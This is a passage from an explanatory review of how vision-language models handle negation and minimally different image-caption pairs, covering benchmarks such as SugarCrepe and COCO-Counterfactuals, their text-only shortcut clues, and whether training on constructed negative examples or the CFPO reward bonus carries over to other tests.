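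More captions of the same kind don't seem to help. Kamath and colleagues tested OpenCLIP models, which score how well a caption fits a picture instead of answering in words. Each of 800 pictures came with four captions about what an object is not. For a red apple, the captions might be "not red", "not round", "not shiny" and "not blue", and only the last is true. A model that ignores the "not" gives the true caption the lowest score, because "blue" describes the apple worst. The smallest model scored 11.5% and none of the four larger ones scored more than 13.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Across 32 models, trained on between 80 million and two billion image-caption pairs, extra computing power helped only slightly. Adding captions translated from other languages raised the smallest model's score to 15.5%, still well below chance.

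This is good evidence about OpenCLIP, the only model family that was scaled up systematically, but weaker evidence about models that answer in words. On the same test, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 22.2% and its o1 scored 64.7%, while people scored 100%. Both models are from 2024, and OpenAI hasn't published their training data, but o1's score suggests that developers can improve performance on negation by means other than collecting more web captions.

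One way to get the missing information is to ask for it. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 COCO photographs under different instructions. With COCO's original instructions, 2% of the captions contained a real negation. This rose to 12% with the instructions written for Molmo's data, which ask for counts and positions, and to 52% with instructions that asked for negations directly. Requiring longer captions without asking for negations didn't have this effect. So people can supply negations easily enough, but a caption that mentions a missing dog is only half of a structured example, because somebody also has to find the same scene with a dog in it.

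### Finding the pictures and checking them

Minimally different pairs hardly exist among ordinary photographs. The workers who paired photographs for VQA v2 often found no suitable match, and the pairs they made differ in many ways besides the answer. In *COCO-Counterfactuals*, Le, Lal and Howard (2023) call it infeasible to collect such pairs from existing photographs, because even pictures that fit the same caption vary so much. Misleading photographs are no easier to pair, and MVI-Bench's developers had to make most of the normal counterparts by editing.

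Someone also has to confirm that each negative example is correct. A checker can confirm that a picture contains a fork by finding one, but confirming that it doesn't requires searching the whole table, including areas partly hidden by other objects. Even so, POPE's "no" labels were better than its "yes" labels. But its doubtful "no" labels were far more common for plausible objects than for random ones, and plausible absent objects make more useful tests.

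Changing a word in a caption doesn't always make it false. If "a man and a child sitting on a sofa" becomes "a man and a girl sitting on a sofa", the caption may still be true. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore checked each altered caption in *SugarCrepe* against its picture by hand. C-VQA's developers also had people check every item.

### Making pairs automatically

If natural pairs are so hard to find, the obvious alternative is to generate them. Le and colleagues did this with captions from COCO:

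1. A program hides one noun in a caption, and a language model suggests ten replacements. "A small child lounges with a remote in his hand" might become the same sentence with "toy" in place of "remote". The program does this for each noun.
2. A second model measures how similar the old and new captions are. The program discards new captions that are too different or too similar, and keeps the most natural-sounding of the rest.
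3. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, draws a picture for each caption. Normally one changed word can alter the child's face, clothes and surroundings as well. A technique called Prompt-to-Prompt prevents much of this by reusing part of the first picture's internal layout for the second.
4. The program draws 100 such pairs for every pair of captions, varying how much of the layout they share. CLIP, the OpenAI model that OpenCLIP reproduces, then selects the best pair.

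For the last step, CLIP turns every caption and picture into a vector. Let ΔT be the difference between the two caption vectors and ΔI the difference between the two picture vectors. The program first requires each picture to fit its own caption reasonably well, then picks the pair with the highest

(ΔT · ΔI) / (|ΔT| |ΔI|).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two differences. It is high when the pictures differ in the same way as the captions.

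Le and colleagues got 24,508 caption pairs from 25,014 captions, then made 100 pairs of pictures for each caption pair, about 2.45 million in total. For 29% of the caption pairs, none of the 100 passed the filter. They kept one pair of pictures for each of the remaining caption pairs, which left 17,410.

People then looked at every remaining picture and chose which of the two captions fitted it better, or answered "both" or "neither". They chose the intended caption for 79.10% of the pictures made from original captions, but for only 67.27% of those made from altered ones. For 18.43% of the altered pictures, they chose the original caption, so the picture apparently didn't show the change. Le and colleagues suggest that reusing the first picture's layout may have caused this. Reusing the layout helps keep the rest of the picture the same, but it can also preserve the detail that was supposed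 to change.

A structured example needs both pictures to be right. The two percentages imply that between 46% and 67% of the pairs meet this requirement. To get 10,000 good pairs, a tester would have to generate roughly 15,000 to 22,000 pairs and have people check 30,000 to 43,000 pictures. Generating the pairs is easy, but most of the human checking remains.

The pipeline changes only nouns, so it can't make a five-legged dog or a green banana from an ordinary caption. Because CLIP chose the pictures, Le and colleagues consider the set unsuitable for testing CLIP. They tested two other matching models instead. Given a picture, BridgeTower ranked the right caption first 51% less often than on ordinary COCO, and Flava 57% less often. Using only the pictures that people had matched correctly reduced these drops to 41% and 47%. Some of the remaining drop may be because the generated set has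 twice as many captions to search through as the COCO set used for comparison.

### Clues that give the wrong caption away

Negatives made for a test can also be too easy, because the process that makes them leaves detectable traces. Hsieh and colleagues examined tests in which a model must choose between a true caption for a picture and a slightly altered false one, called a hard negative. Simple rules had produced many of the false captions, including some, such as "The grass is eating the horse," that a reader can reject without the picture. On nine of ten such tasks, a program that judged only the captions' plausibility or grammar beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

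To build SugarCrepe, researchers asked ChatGPT to write sensible false captions, removed those that were accidentally true, and balanced the rest. For example, if a plausibility checker scored the true caption higher by a certain margin in 80 items and the false one higher by the same margin in 30, they would keep all 30 and a random 30 of the 80, so that the checker's scores no longer predicted the answer. They balanced for plausibility and grammar together, after which both checkers picked the true caption in about 50% of the 7,512 remaining items, no better than chance.

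They left out captions with an added "no" or "not". In the earlier tests, those words appeared mostly in false captions, so a model could reject any caption that contained one. Balancing plausibility and grammar can't remove that clue. A test in which negated captions are true as often as they are false could remove it, but this requires true negated captions, which people seldom write.

The balancing also worked only against the checkers that Hsieh and colleagues had used. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) audited 17 tests of this type, including SugarCrepe. They trained a model to write captions, then trained it further on COCO, the source of SugarCrepe's true captions. When the model chose the likelier caption without seeing the picture, it averaged 82.4% on SugarCrepe, while CLIP scored 72.9% with the pictures. Without the extra COCO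 training, the caption model scored 79.0%.

One clue is length. A language model's score for a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. None of these can be above zero, so longer sentences tend to score lower. Some of SugarCrepe's false captions add an object, as when "a cat on a sofa" becomes "a cat and a dog on a sofa", which makes them longer than the true ones. LLaMA2-13B, a language model that can't see pictures, got 92.0% of these right by choosing the caption with the higher total. When the researchers divided the total by the number of tokens, its accuracy fell to 16.3%, far below chance. A clue that is wrong this often is still useful, because a tester or a trained model can reverse it.

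Udandarao and colleagues also ran other text-only models on the balanced set. The grammar checker used for the balancing averaged 52.7%, but two closely related ones reached about 68%, and another language model, Flan-T5-XL, reached 79.5%. Filtering with one more model would presumably still leave clues that other models could use.

A better design uses two pictures and two captions, with each caption true of only one picture. As with VQA v2's paired photographs, a model that ignores the pictures must get one of the two wrong, however good the clues in the captions are. This works only if the pictures don't contain clues of their own. If one is a photograph and the other is generated, a model can learn to tell them apart by style. COCO-Counterfactuals avoids this by generating both.

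### Learning the contrast or learning the clue

Developers want negative examples for training as well as testing, and on VQA-CP the first results looked excellent. CSS, a method from 2020, hides the objects in a picture or the words in a question that matter most for the answer, and trains the model not to give its usual answer to the damaged version. Mutant, from the same year, makes more varied changes, such as removing an object or changing its colour, and supplies the new answer. CSS reached 58.95% on VQA-CP v2 and Mutant reached 61.72%, while the base model, UpDn, scored 39.74%. (The best version of CSS builds on Learned-Mixin+H, which already scored about 52%, so the examples themselves added about seven points.)

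Niu and colleagues object that such examples balance training data that VQA-CP was meant to keep lopsided. Balancing the data is a good way for a developer to fix a known bias, but the resulting score doesn't show how a model would handle a bias that nobody had noticed. It also doesn't show that the model makes better use of the pictures, as Teney and colleagues demonstrated with their guessing baselines.

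Hsieh and colleagues tested more directly what models learn from negatives. They trained CLIP on COCO in the ordinary way, and then with one kind of false caption added. The table gives percent accuracy without and with the false captions.

| False captions added in training | Older, rule-made test of the same kind | Nearest part of SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|
| One word or phrase replaced | 77.1 → 94.5 | 84.8 → 88.3 |
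| Two words or phrases swapped | 68.8 → 94.5 | 70.8 → 76.2 |
| "No" or "not" added | 61.2 → 99.5 | 85.6 → 85.8 |

In the last row, the clearest case, the model became almost perfect at rejecting negated captions but gained almost nothing on SugarCrepe's captions with an added object or attribute. It had probably learned to treat "no" and "not" as signs of a wrong caption. In the other two rows, three to five points of the 17-to-26-point improvement carried over to the cleaner test. Even that may overstate the improvement, since SugarCrepe turned out to have clues too.

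Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* by giving models a third caption, reworded but still true. If the original caption says that a dog is holding a frisbee, the reworded one might say that it is grasping the frisbee. The model has to rank both true captions above the false one.

The table shows the results, in percent, for captions with one word or phrase replaced. DAC-LLM is a version of CLIP that other researchers trained on false captions and on additional descriptions of each picture. The three rows that begin with "Trained" are Kamath and colleagues' own models. "Inconsistent" means the model ranked one true caption above the false one and the other true caption below it.

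| Model | Original beats false caption | Both true captions beat it | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 |
| Trained with false captions | 73.9 | 55.7 | 21.0 |
| Trained with reworded true captions | 58.5 | 49.8 | 15.8 |
| Trained with both | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 |
| Random ranking | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

DAC-LLM outscores CLIP by 26 points on the usual measure, but by only two when the reworded caption is also counted. On average, it scored the reworded true captions slightly lower than the false ones. This happened because every slightly altered caption in training was wrong, so the model could do well by detecting alterations, regardless of their meaning.

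Training only on reworded true captions caused the opposite mistake, since the model never saw an alteration that made a caption false. Training on both kinds of alteration gave the best result on the stricter measure, though still below the 97% that people scored. The improvement was also specific to the kind of change. A model trained only on swapped phrases scored 51.6% on replaced ones, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on both.

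These results support the case for more negative examples, with one condition. Models need negatives because ordinary captions do little to teach them to attend to a "not" or a single changed word. But a large supply of false captions alone mostly teaches a model to recognise how the captions were made. Each kind of change therefore also needs true examples that look equally altered, which doubles the work of making and checking examples.

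### Whether the gains carry over

CLIP is an old model that only matches captions to pictures, so its failures may not apply to current models that answer in words. But experiments on CLIP provide the best-controlled evidence on whether training with constructed examples helps elsewhere.

Le and colleagues trained CLIP on real pairs from COCO, with and without their generated pairs, and ran each experiment from 25 random starting points. They tested the resulting models on Flickr30k, a different collection of captioned photographs. The figures are averages over six measures of how well the model found the right caption or picture.

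| Training data | Average score on Flickr30k (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 84.13 |
| 13,928 real pairs | 89.06 |
| 13,928 pairs, half of them generated | 89.05 |
| 34,820 pairs, 60% of them generated | 89.53 |
| 41,784 pairs, 67% of them generated | 89.41 |

Training on generated pairs worked about as well as training on real ones, which is useful where real pairs are scarce. But adding about 21,000 generated pairs to the real ones raised scores by only half a point, and adding more didn't help. Training gave several models an average relative gain of 24.3% on held-out examples made by the same pipeline, so most of what they learned seems specific to such examples.

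Removing the pictures that people had matched wrongly made almost no difference. Le and colleagues take this as a sign that the training tolerates noise. But those errors spoil the contrast within each pair, so the result could also mean that this contrast wasn't the main source of the gain.

A small experiment in the 2026 study by Kamath and colleagues gives similar evidence for a more recent model. They trained LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, and its score on a counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Training on the same amount of data with little counting raised it to 50.7%. The additional counting examples helped, but the 3.7-point difference between the two versions amounts to about 19 of the test's 507 pictures, and the test measured the skill the model had practised.

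*CFPO* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids the shortage by not adding negatives. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a question and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. Correct answers earn the usual reward, and the model also earns a bonus if its answer depends on the picture.

To calculate the bonus, the program finds the parts of the picture that receive unusually high attention from the words of the question, more than two standard deviations above the average. It replaces what the model takes from those parts with an average over the whole picture. Let Δ be the log-probability of the answer with the intact picture minus its log-probability with those parts blanked. The bonus is proportional to

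e^Δ − Δ − 1.

This resembles the subtraction in CF-VQA, but it is part of training instead of a correction to the final answer. The bonus is zero when blanking the picture doesn't change the answer's probability. It grows fastest when the picture makes the answer more likely, but it also grows when the picture makes it less likely, so the reward for correct answers has to keep the model accurate.

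Yu and colleagues used two standard algorithms, GRPO and DAPO, to train a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 38,870 reasoning questions, and then added their bonus to each algorithm. The table gives accuracy in percent. MARS-Bench is another test of reasoning from assumptions.

| Test | GRPO | GRPO with bonus | DAPO | DAPO with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-VQA, real photographs | 63.76 | 64.21 | 65.27 | 67.40 |
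| MARS-Bench | 48.35 | 49.39 | 50.26 | 53.21 |
| POPE | 87.09 | 87.92 | 88.37 | 88.46 |
| Five maths and logic tests | 47.73 | 49.61 | 49.45 | 53.72 |
| All ten tests | 53.88 | 55.30 | 55.60 | 58.49 |

The gains extend to different kinds of tests, but they are small. The "3.17%-6.25%" in the abstract is a relative improvement, and the average scores rose by only 1.4 and 2.9 percentage points. On POPE, which asks about absent objects, the bonus added less than a point with either algorithm. It had its largest effect on maths and logic, which are probably the closest match to the training questions.

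Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the scores far more than the bonus did. Before any training, the model scored 37.08% on C-VQA and 33.52% on POPE, where always answering "yes" would give 50%. It must often have failed to answer in the required form, so much of the rise to 87% probably comes from learning that form rather than from better use of the picture.

The strength of the bonus also mattered. With DAPO, another setting that Yu and colleagues tried raised the overall average by only 0.8 points instead of 2.9. The main results use the settings with the highest averages on these same ten tests, which is a milder form of the tuning on test data that had inflated methods' scores on VQA-CP.

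Fine-tuning on WhatIfVis is perhaps the closest thing to a direct test of transfer in current models. Training on places and times helped with colour but hardly with weight. A stronger experiment would train one copy of a current model on one kind of matched pair, such as pictures with and without an object, and a second copy on the same number of ordinary examples. Both copies would then be tested on missing objects, recoloured objects, what-if questions and false notes. If the first copy did better only on missing objects, it would have learned little beyond that kind of item.
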